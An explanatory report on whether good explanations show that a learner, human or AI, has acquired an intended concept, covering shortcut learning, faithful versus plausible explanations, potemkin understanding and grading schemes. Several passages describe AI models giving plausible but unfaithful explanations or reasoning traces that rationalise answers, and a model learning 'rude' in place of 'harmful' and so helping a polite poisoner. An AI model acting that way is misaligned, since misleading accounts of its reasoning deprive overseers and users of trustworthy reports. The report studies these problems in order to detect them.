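# Whether good explanations show that a learner has acquired the intended concept

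## What does it mean to acquire a concept, and what counts as explaining it?

Concept learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine learns to sort things into categories and to reason about them as members of those categories. A child learns which animals are dogs, a physics student learns what counts as a force, and an image classifier learns which X-rays show pneumonia. The teacher has a category in mind, the intended concept, and uses examples, instruction or both to teach it to a person or AI system, the learner. The teacher usually cannot inspect the rule the learner ends up with, and has to infer it from the learner's answers and sometimes the learner's own explanation of them.

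Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes a mental-representation view, the default in cognitive science, on which a concept is an item in the mind, often something like a word in an inner language. On the rival abilities view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The choice between these views matters less for testing than one might expect, because on either view the evidence comes from what the learner does. "Application" here means using the concept to sort cases, produce examples or draw conclusions.

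The dispute that matters more for explanations is whether concepts are definitions. On the classical theory, a concept is a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does, as "unmarried man" is for "bachelor". If people sorted things that way, explaining a concept would just mean stating the definition they were using. But in experiments, people recognise a penguin as a bird more slowly and less reliably than they recognise typical birds, which would be odd if they were checking a definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people draw on typical features, remembered examples and theories about causes, in a mixture that varies by occasion, and they seem to have some concepts they can't easily put into words. So a learner's explanation is separate from how they sort things, and the two can disagree.

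### The red square

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to acquire the concept "square" and shows it coloured figures, each labelled "square" or "not square". By accident, every square is red and none of the other figures is. A learner that has acquired "red" instead will label all of these figures correctly. It will also correctly label new figures from the same source, because the squares, and only the squares, are red there too.

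Accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key. Write c(x) for the key's answer on figure x and h(x) for the learner's; accuracy is then the proportion of test figures for which h(x) = c(x). Two rules that agree on every figure in the test get the same accuracy, however far apart they are elsewhere. In the toy case at least four simple rules fit the pile:

| Rule the learner follows | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Red circle |
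|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" (intended) | yes | no | yes | no |
| "red" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "red and square" | yes | no | no | no |
| "red or square" | yes | no | yes | yes |

The pile contains only figures like those in the first two columns, where all four rules agree. The teacher can detect a learner that has acquired "red" by testing it with a blue square, but also needs a red circle to detect one that has acquired "red or square".

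The same thing happens with real networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the layout changed, because it had learned the object's location and ignored its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over location, so in one sense the network made no mistake, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the choice of intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

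A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the examples seen but differs from the intended concept elsewhere. The standard test of a machine-learning system is poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because researchers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern appears in both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Animals also learn shortcuts. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour, which their eyes can barely do, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

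In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues what people want it to pursue. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that another kind of alignment has to come first, in which humans and AI systems understand the world through the same concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" based on the snow in the background of wolf photographs. In this report, "alignment" means only a match between the learner's concept and the intended one.

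Rane and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that raises the question of how good the evidence for such a match could ever be. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and whatever the linguist sees the speaker do will fit all of them. The red square is a much milder problem, since it is easy to draw a blue square to separate the shape from the redness. But the thought experiment is still relevant to explanations, because a learner that has attached the word "square" to redness can sincerely repeat the teacher's words, "I picked it because it is a square", while its concept is still "red".

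### Three kinds of explanation

From here on, "explanation" means what a learner says in its own words to state its rule, define the concept or give reasons for an answer. Researchers collect explanations in three forms, each relevant to a different question.

A stated rule or definition covers every case. Asked what makes something a square, a learner might answer "four equal sides and four right angles" or "it has to be red". A teacher can work out what either rule implies for figures the learner hasn't seen, then check those predictions. That makes a stated rule the most useful of the three for predicting mistakes. But a learner can also recite a textbook definition of "square" without ever having applied it to a figure. In one study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models puzzles in which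 a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation. The models had to state the rule in words and also apply it to a new grid.

A learner that gives reasons for one answer commits itself to much less than one that defines the concept. "This one is a square because its sides are equal" is about a single figure, and doesn't show whether the learner would also call a rhombus a square. But such reasons are closer to an actual decision. "Because it is red" would reveal that the learner was relying on color, even if it could recite the textbook definition when asked.

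A reasoning trace is text that a learner writes while working towards an answer. People produce one when they show their working, and language models produce one called a "chain of thought". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers, with insight into the model as a by-product. A trace can show intermediate steps that a finished explanation leaves out, such as comparing the new figure's colour with the earlier ones.

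The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation matters. In what Sun calls a predict-then-explain design, the model produces an answer from the question, then an explanation from the question and the answer. In an explain-then-predict design, it writes the explanation first and uses it to produce the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, draw a similar line between "rationalizing" models, which have an answer before they write the explanation, and "reasoning" models, which do not. With today's chatbots, a line in the prompt can be enough to set the order. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires an answer field followed by an explanation field of one to three sentences, while a separate prompt elicits a chain of thought.

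Text that comes before an answer might have helped to produce it, but text that comes after cannot have. Even text that comes before may not have helped, since, as Sun notes, a coherent trace may rationalise an answer instead of reflecting the factors that led to it. For example, a model could settle on "yes" because it detects red, then write about right angles before giving that answer.

### Performance and competence

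Beger and colleagues use cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is what a learner observably does, such as its score on a test, and competence is the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. A student can do well by cheating, without having the competence, or can know the material but panic and do badly. Both examples come from Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, who criticize researchers studying language models for mostly considering cases like the first and overlooking cases like the second.

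Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task on top of tracking grammar, and a model can fail only the extra task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a parallel case from a false-belief test, which checks whether a learner can keep track of what someone else wrongly believes. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

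This counts against treating explanations as direct evidence of competence. Explaining is itself a performance with its own demands, such as vocabulary and some grasp of what the questioner wants, so a learner can do it well or badly for reasons unrelated to squares.

Researchers also disagree about whose standard competence should meet. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by whether the learner's method is general. They argue that a network that adds numbers by a procedure no human uses can still add, whereas a giant table of memorised sums cannot. Beger and colleagues ask whether the learner found the abstraction the puzzle's designers had in mind, but they note that missing it does not make a rule that fits the examples incorrect. The definition of a shortcut given above settles the easy cases. A learner that checks whether a figure's diagonals are equal and bisect each other at right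 angles will agree with the side-and-angle definition on every figure, so it has acquired "square" by an unusual route, while a learner that checks for red has not acquired the concept. The hard cases are rules that differ from the intended concept only on examples nobody is likely to meet, and there the answer depends on what the teacher wanted the concept for.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

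*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused standards for a good explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. If the learner that sorts by colour says "it has four equal sides", its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "it is red" would be faithful, but a geometry teacher would mark it wrong.

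It is true that the red square has four equal sides, but that statement can still be unfaithful as an explanation. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), even a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning.

Human graders can measure only how convincing an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its output, by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons. If the account is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. They also think that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies, and that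 evaluators should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Answering that requires tests of the learner's behaviour or its internals.

### Four cases

A teacher who collects both an answer and an explanation can mark each as right or wrong. An explanation is right if it states the intended concept, whether or not it is faithful.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
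| **Application right** | The learner has the intended concept; or it follows a shortcut that works on these items and has picked up the correct wording elsewhere. | The learner follows a shortcut and reports it; or it has the concept and cannot put it into words. |
| **Application wrong** | The learner can recite the concept without being able to use it; or it has the concept and slipped in carrying it out. | The learner has acquired a different concept, or none; or it misunderstood the task. |

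Science teachers have worked with a version of this table for decades. Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015), in *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions*, trace two of its cells to a 1992 paper on physics tests. In that paper, a "false positive" is a Newtonian answer reached by non-Newtonian reasoning, and a "false negative" is a non-Newtonian answer reached by Newtonian reasoning. The paper attributed false negatives to carelessness and worried much more about false positives, which are hard to eliminate from a multiple-choice test. One remedy is the two-tier test, in which students pick an answer and then a reason, and earn credit only if both are right. This is a sensible way to award marks, but it loses diagnostic information because "no credit" covers three cells that call for quite different teaching.

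Two examples come from 2025 AI models solving the grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead stated a rule of finding the rarest colour codes, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. In another, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the first two shapes in a list sorted by size and then by colour code. That rule also fitted all the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong output on the test grid. The two models made much the same mistake, and they are in different rows of the table only because of which test grids were chosen.

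When Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid. Some of these errors may have come from misreading the image rather than from reciting a rule without understanding it, because the models also had trouble determining the size of the grid. A learner that misjudges the size will fail however well it understands the rule. We also can't safely assume that a machine was careless, as we might with a physics student. Distinguishing a slip from an inability takes more items, preferably including some that require the concept but can be solved without reading an image.

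The top right cell is ambiguous, which matters in classrooms. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (2026), a paper on an AI tutor for students writing code, warns that students may appear to progress through their tasks without being able to explain their programs. Some may have hit on code that works for reasons they don't understand, while others may understand it but lack the words to explain it. Another task of the same kind will not separate the two groups, but a changed task, the programming equivalent of a blue square, might.

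In the bottom right cell, a learner may say that squares are the red shapes, reject a blue square and accept a red circle. The explanation and the answers are both wrong, but they agree with each other, and the teacher knows which examples to show next.

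## Why might an explanation show more than accuracy does?

In the red-square lesson, four simple rules fit the two kinds of figure. More examples rule out some alternatives but can still leave many. If figures differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are red, large or tilted, there are 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of figure. Let a rule be any way of answering yes or no for each kind. After the teacher has labelled 100 kinds, 924 are still unlabelled, so 2^924 rules fit every label, a number with 279 digits. Each new label halves the number of remaining rules, but for any unlabelled kind, exactly half of those rules give "yes" and half give "no".

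Many rules can fit the same examples, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Learners still generalise because they favour some rules over others. People tend towards simple rules, and a neural network tends to learn whatever rules its design and training make easy to find. A learner whose tendencies differ from the teacher's may settle on a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents underdetermination in fields from medical imaging to genomics, where the same training procedure could return many models that scored equally well on the test set but could behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies the problem based on how many ways of fitting the data give different predictions elsewhere.

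Accuracy can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answer on every test item. Asking the learner to state its rule can help, because the rule also implies answers for figures outside the test and so may expose a shortcut that nobody was looking for. For example, Beger and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4's rule about the second smallest of the rarest colour codes by reading the rule it stated. The numbers in the puzzles they used only represented colours, so nobody had a reason to design a puzzle on which that rule would fail.

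### How much is a good explanation worth?

All this assumes that the learner's explanations are related to how it sorts figures. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose that 50 of 100 learners have the intended concept and the other 50 have a shortcut. All of them do equally well on the test, so a learner's score leaves the chance that it has the concept at 50%. The teacher then asks each learner for an explanation, and 40 of the learners with the concept (80%) give a good one, as do 5 of those with the shortcut (10%). Of the 45 good explanations, 40 come from learners with the concept, so hearing one raises the chance from 50% to 89%. But if 35 of the shortcut learners (70%) can also give a good explanation, hearing one raises the chance only to 53%.

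Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds after a good explanation = odds before × P(good explanation | concept) / P(good explanation | shortcut)

The ratio on the right is 8 in the first case and about 1.14 in the second. For a correct answer on a red square it is exactly 1, which is why accuracy did not help. The table also includes a case in which most learners who have the concept struggle to put it into words. All the numbers are illustrative.

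| Learners with the concept who explain well | Learners with the shortcut who explain well | Chance of the concept after a good explanation | Chance of the concept after a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

In the last row, a good explanation is still fairly strong evidence that a learner has the concept, even though most learners who have it can't give one. A poor explanation in that row is only weak evidence that the learner lacks it. The value of a good explanation as evidence depends less on how often learners with the concept give one than on how often learners without it do.

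The chance that a learner who gives a good explanation has the concept also depends on how many learners had it to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 did, that chance would be just under one half even with the favourable rates of 80% and 10%, because only 8 of the 17 learners who gave good explanations would have the concept.

The teacher couldn't make up for weak evidence by asking repeatedly. With a ratio of 1.14, it would take 16 good explanations in a row to provide as much evidence as one in the favourable case, and only if each were independent of the others. They wouldn't be independent, because a learner that has picked up the textbook wording for "square" will produce it every time.

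A learner that openly states the shortcut gives strong evidence of having it. Suppose half the learners have the shortcut, and 20% of them say "it has to be red" when the teacher asks, while 1% of the others say it by mistake. Anyone who says it then has a 95% chance of having the shortcut. This holds even if most of the remaining shortcut learners recite a perfect definition, so asking can be worthwhile even when a good answer would prove almost nothing.

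### Learning what people value

Mistaking "red" for "square" does little harm, but learning the wrong concept is more serious when a system is supposed to learn what people want. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers which goals would make those actions sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this fails when the program and the person use different concepts to interpret the situation.

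In one example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. A program that assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

The standard method estimates P(R | ζ), the probability of the rewards R given the observed path ζ, assuming the person knows which moves are possible. Rane and colleagues' joint method instead estimates P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's own picture of the possible moves, which may be simpler than the real one. They compared the two methods on grid mazes with passages through some of the obstacles. Some simulated walkers assumed every obstacle was solid, so in two of the three mazes they saw no route to their favourite goal. The standard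 method confidently inferred that these walkers preferred the other goal, while the joint method correctly identified their favourite. The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to the joint method's.

They also give an upper limit on how much worse a program can do by ignoring the person's picture. The limit grows with the size of the mismatch, the largest possible reward and the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. The factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but it means a small conceptual difference could greatly reduce the reward earned by a program that plans far ahead.

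Alice's path fits both hypotheses about what she likes. She could have cleared this up by saying "I couldn't find a way into the courtyard", because that explanation fits only one of them.

An AI system can also get the human concept itself wrong. Suppose a company trains a model on moderators' verdicts about which requests are harmful, and nearly all the harmful requests in the data are rude. A model that has acquired the concept "rude" instead will match the moderators' verdicts on most new requests like those in the data, but it will also help someone who asks politely how to poison a person. Giving it a stronger motive to avoid harm wouldn't fix this, because it would only avoid rudeness more diligently. Aligning concepts is therefore a condition for aligning values. Rane and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than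 a short, wide one containing the same amount. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who got more.

Researchers on machine ethics have a similar worry. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors called in *Nature* in 2026 for tests of moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. UAB, the university of one of the co-authors, says evidence of moral competence would be critical in decisions such as allocating organ transplants.

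However, asking a model for its moral reasons raises the same problem as the 70% case. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes lowering the 70% by challenging individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail there. This would work only if models hadn't also learned the usual answers to the usual challenges.

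### Why a definition is better evidence about a person

Examiners ask people a few questions and infer from the answers what else they understand. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) works out when that inference is justified. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, f*. The set F_h contains every interpretation a human might have, and F_l contains every one a language model might have. Each member of F_h other than f* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

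A keystone is a minimal set of questions S, drawn from X, such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must equal f*. A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have the concept.

In the example of the coloured figures, suppose people could understand "square" only in the four ways tabulated earlier. A blue square and a red circle would then form a keystone, because each of the three wrong rules misclassifies one of them. Anyone who classifies both correctly will therefore classify every other figure correctly too.

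A learner whose rule is "square, unless it is green" gets full marks on those two questions, because it accepts the blue square and rejects the red circle, but it will reject every green square. When a language model passes the keystone with f ≠ f* in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. Each string that the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

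*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines a keystone as a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Its main result is that keystones are also valid tests for language models if the set of ways a model might interpret the concept (F_l) is the same as the set for humans (F_h). A weaker condition would be enough, namely that F_l contains no wrong interpretation that passes the keystone. But nobody has a list of the interpretations in F_l, and we can't infer one from high exam scores, because a model with potemkin understanding would get high scores too.

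A definition is a common keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the correct pattern is five, seven and five). This person's haikus will all contain the same error, and we would expect their definition to contain it too, because both come from the same false belief. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people generally misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways like this. Memorising good wording for a concept one can't use also takes effort, and few people would do it for hundreds of concepts.

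Unlike a person, a language model has trained on huge amounts of text in which people define haikus, so it can learn the wording whether or not it can count syllables. Its definition and its poems need not come from the same belief. With a perfect keystone, a person with the wrong concept would have no chance of giving a good explanation, but the chance for a model with the wrong concept could be anything, so a tester has to measure it.

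Mancoridis and colleagues concede that one definition may not be enough even for people. A teacher might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. So they tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications of examples, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions of the same sort. The extra requirements led to only modest gains. The seven models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, misapplied many concepts that they had defined correctly.

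Exam scores are still informative. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. But we can't infer from the score that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

The framework simplifies a good deal. It assumes that every concept has a single correct interpretation, which suits "square" better than "fair", and that a learner has one fixed f, although a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. It also assumes that a definition is a keystone for people. In response to the worry that people would fail the same questions, the paper offers examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples give the assumption some support, but students sometimes recite definitions they can't use, so the rate of such failures among people is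 low rather than zero.

### Could a harder test do the same job?

Instead of asking for an explanation, the teacher could draw a blue square and ask the learner to classify it. If 95% of learners with the concept accept the blue square and only 5% of those with the shortcut do, one correct answer raises the chance that the learner has the concept from 50% to 95%. That is stronger evidence than the explanation provides in the favourable case, and it doesn't depend on how well the learner talks.

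In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models on addition problems with more digits than the models had seen in training. The models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy collapsed on longer problems. Since longer sums need no new rule, a learner that had acquired addition should have coped, or at least got worse gradually. The researchers also examined six published methods for steering models towards the right rule. Many of these extended the lengths a model could handle, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond them.

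However, the researchers knew what to vary, because addition has an obvious direction in which to make problems harder, unlike concepts such as "harmful" and "fair". Barman and colleagues add that some tests presented as going beyond the training data may stay close to it, so a model can pass them by handling small changes. Even a demanding test is a finite set of examples, so the counting argument applies to it too.

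Random variation can catch some shortcuts that nobody has thought of. If a computer picks each figure's colour, size and position independently of its shape, a rule based on any one of those features will fail on about half of the figures, even if the teacher never suspected that feature. But this only covers features that somebody decided to vary, and nobody had decided to vary the metal token on the hospital X-rays.

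An explanation gives the teacher a hypothesis to test about what the learner has acquired. A teacher who hears "it has to be red" can draw a blue square to test this and get stronger evidence. This is perhaps the best reason to ask for explanations, and it doesn't require the teacher to trust them. But a learner may be unable to report what it relies on. The X-ray classifier, for example, couldn't mention a token because it didn't produce words.

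### Explanations need interpreting too

A stated rule is made of words, and the learner might mean something unexpected by them. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations*, where the paradox is that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule", in the wording that *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reproduces. Saul Kripke's version, from 1982, uses addition. Suppose that a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Define a function called "quus":

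x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Someone then asks the person for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if "+" has always meant plus to them, and 5 if it has always meant quus. All their past sums fit both meanings. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

Saying "I add the two numbers together" doesn't show that the person means addition, because "add" might have meant quus all along, a function that matches addition in every case they have worked out so far. Explaining "add" in terms of counting raises the same problem for "count". *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) gives the general form of this regress, in which any interpretation can itself be interpreted in different ways. The teacher's instructions are also open to different interpretations. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem*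 (2021) warns that a highly advanced machine may find readings of its rules that are valid but that people don't approve of.

One reply is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125. Language models have something similar, since after training they assign a probability to each possible next word in any context, including new contexts. Barman and colleagues answer that we still need a reason to think that the disposition is for plus, or that probabilities formed on the training data extend in the right way to different data.

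Kripke answered that no inner fact settles the matter, and that an extension of the rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. He attributed this answer to Wittgenstein, though few other scholars do. Barman and colleagues think this practice helps people more than models, because other speakers hold a person to the rule all the time, whereas a model under test is only compared with a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. Users can correct a model as they work with it, for instance by telling it that its concept of something is too broad, but *Rationalize* (2026) points out that they then have no reliable way to tell whether the concept has changed as intended.

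At full strength, the sceptical argument applies equally to explanations, test scores, and the belief that one's neighbour means plus, so it isn't an objection to explanations in particular. A milder version is more useful to someone designing a test, who needs to consider only the odd interpretations this learner might really have. Two people with ordinary schooling hardly ever differ about what "+" means, but the digit experiments showed that a model learning addition that works only up to a certain length is a realistic possibility.

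The same words can have more than one sensible reading. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has bold shapes and very little text in mind, but the AI agent produces bright colours and cartoons.

A tester can make such differences less likely by asking for the rule in a form that anyone can compute with. Barman and colleagues did this with 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model had to write the general function behind a problem, with variables in place of the numbers, and apply it to the variant's values. The tester can run the function to check it, without debating what the model meant by "total" or "each". If the function is right but the answer is wrong, the model misapplied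 the function.

### Explaining as one ability among several

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks understanding involves more than the ability to explain, so on her view a good explanation may not settle whether someone understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), she holds that a person who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over the reasons, which means being able to manipulate them and draw a variety of inferences. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* lists the abilities in her account of the moral case as giving explanations, following them and drawing moral conclusions.

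Hills's example is the claim that giving to charity is right because people in great need are owed help. Someone can accept this because another person told them, while barely understanding how the reason supports the conclusion. They would still give a good explanation if asked. A teacher could test their understanding by asking about a charity whose money goes to people who are already well off. Someone with cognitive control will notice that the reason no longer applies, while someone who has only learned the sentence may repeat it. On this view, a good explanation directly displays one of the abilities and is indirect evidence of the others. The strength of that indirect evidence depends on how reliably the abilities occur together in the kind of learner being tested.

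Emily Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, accepts that explaining, drawing conclusions and answering questions are all part of understanding why, but denies that this makes understanding a practical skill. Ordinary knowledge, she argues, takes abilities of the same kind. A person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been different. The disagreement matters little to a tester, because on either account the learner has to do more than repeat a sentence. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. This objection is more awkward for anyone testing machines because, if it is correct, a learner could pass tests of every ability on the list and still lack something that moral understanding needs.

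Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who understands something must be able to explain it. Linda Zagzebski connects understanding with the ability to articulate reasons. A chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks by sex, may know that a chick is male without being able to give any reasons. It's harder to believe that someone understands the US Civil War but can't describe how any part of it depended on any other. Stephen Grimm holds that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate. If so, a learner that sorts every figure correctly but can't define "square" may understand what a square is and lack only the words to define it.

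## How are explanations graded as correct, incomplete or incorrect?

The arithmetic in the last section relied on sorting explanations into good and poor, but two graders following different rules can give the same explanation different marks. The schemes in this section all compare an explanation with an answer that the teacher or test designer considers right. A grade can therefore show whether a learner stated the intended concept, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

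### Counting pieces of reasoning

One way to grade an explanation is to count the correct statements in it. *An Investigation into the Correlations between Students' Written Responses to Lecture-Tutorial Questions* (2015) did this with answers from 454 students in introductory college astronomy courses. One question shows a space probe halfway between Earth and Mars and asks where the net gravitational force on it from the two planets would be strongest, and why. The correct answer is "as close to Earth as possible."

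Graders gave each answer two scores from 0 to 3. For correctness, they counted any factual, on-topic statement as a correct piece of reasoning, and anything wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant as an incorrect one. For coherency, they looked at whether the pieces were clear and how the student connected them.

| Score | Correctness | Coherency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An incorrect piece of reasoning | An ambiguous, irrelevant or fragmentary piece |
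| 1 | At least one correct piece | A single complete piece |
| 2 | Two different correct pieces | Two complete pieces, connected |
| 3 | At least three different correct pieces that support the answer | Several connections among at least three complete pieces |

Suppose a student writes that the probe should be next to Earth because Earth's pull is strongest there, Mars's pull is weakest there, and the two pulls act in opposite directions. This explanation is graded complete because it contains three correct pieces. A student who gives only the first reason is graded incomplete, even if they knew the other two. The physics of gravity doesn't determine that the threshold should be three, and a threshold like this partly measures how much effort a student put into writing.

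The criteria are also strict about wording. "Closer to Earth" counts as incorrect reasoning because it doesn't mean "closest to Earth", so one imprecise word can reduce an answer's score to 0.

An answer can score 3 for coherency without being correct. For example, a student could argue in well-connected steps that the probe should be next to Mars. Separate scores keep a grader from mistaking a coherent answer for a correct one, but the researchers lost this distinction in their main analysis by adding the scores together. A student who gives two correct but unconnected reasons (2 + 1) gets the same total as one who gives a well-connected but wrong argument (0 + 3).

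### Scoring right and wrong ideas separately

A teacher can't tell from a count of correct statements what a student has misunderstood. Biology teachers have a better scheme for this, which marks each of nine ideas as present or absent in a student's answer. *EvoGrader* (Moharreri, Ha and Nehm, 2014) describes a program that grades answers to the ACORNS questions, a set of 86 items asking students to explain how a trait evolved. The program was trained on more than 10,000 answers that human graders had scored with this scheme.

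Six of the nine ideas are key ideas in the scientific account: variation among individuals, heredity, competition, limited resources, differences in survival or reproduction, and non-adaptive causes such as genetic drift. The other three are naive ideas that students often bring with them: that a species changes because it needs to, that using a body part makes it evolve, and that individuals adjust to their circumstances and may pass the adjustment on. An answer with only key ideas is "scientific", one with only naive ideas is "naive", one with both is "mixed", and one with neither has no model.

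One student wrote that cacti "had to have developed spines over time" to protect themselves from threats, that having spines became favourable, and that later generations inherited them. The graders found three key ideas (heredity, limited resources and differences in survival) and two naive ones (need and adjustment), so the answer was mixed. Subtracting the naive ideas from the key ideas would have given this student 1 point, the same score as a student who mentioned only heredity. The second student needs to learn more about natural selection, while the first knows a fair amount about it but also thinks that cacti grow spines because they need them.

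Other schemes judge the explanation as a whole. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), ninth-grade students in Hamburg read about two astronauts whose radio fails on a spacewalk. One shouts, but the other hears nothing until they press their helmets together. An expert gave 2 points to a scientifically consistent explanation, 1 to a partially consistent one and 0 to an inconsistent one. To get a 2, a student had to explain both why sound can't travel through space and why it can travel through touching helmets. This scheme is quick to apply and doesn't reward length, but a 1 doesn't show which part the student understood.

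### Telling incomplete answers from wrong ones

In 2013, a competition for computer programs that grade short answers used a set of labels designed for giving feedback. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, define five of them, each by comparison with a reference answer:

- Correct: a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer.
- Partially correct but incomplete: some of the information in the reference answer, but not all.
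- Contradictory: an explicit contradiction of the reference answer.
- Irrelevant: something about the subject that doesn't provide the necessary information.
- Non-domain: nothing about the subject, such as "I don't know".

The competition also had a three-label version, which kept "correct" and "contradictory" and merged the rest into "incorrect", and a two-label version with only "correct" and "incorrect". Merging the labels hides many partly right answers. In one set of training answers, from students using a tutoring program on electricity, 919 of the 2,276 answers (40%) that the two-label version counts as incorrect were partly right.

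It isn't always clear whether an answer is missing something. In one question, students had to explain how a girl with a brown mineral and a black mineral could tell which was harder. A student answered, "The harder will leave a scratch on the other." The reference answer also included the detail that if the black one is harder, the brown one will have a scratch. The student left that out, presumably because it is obvious. Dzikovska and colleagues note that students often skip details that the question implies, while reference answers often include them. They therefore treated the question as part of the student's answer when checking whether that answer implied the reference answer. Even then, teachers had marked some answers as correct although part of the reference answer was neither stated nor strictly implied, because they assumed that the student knew it.

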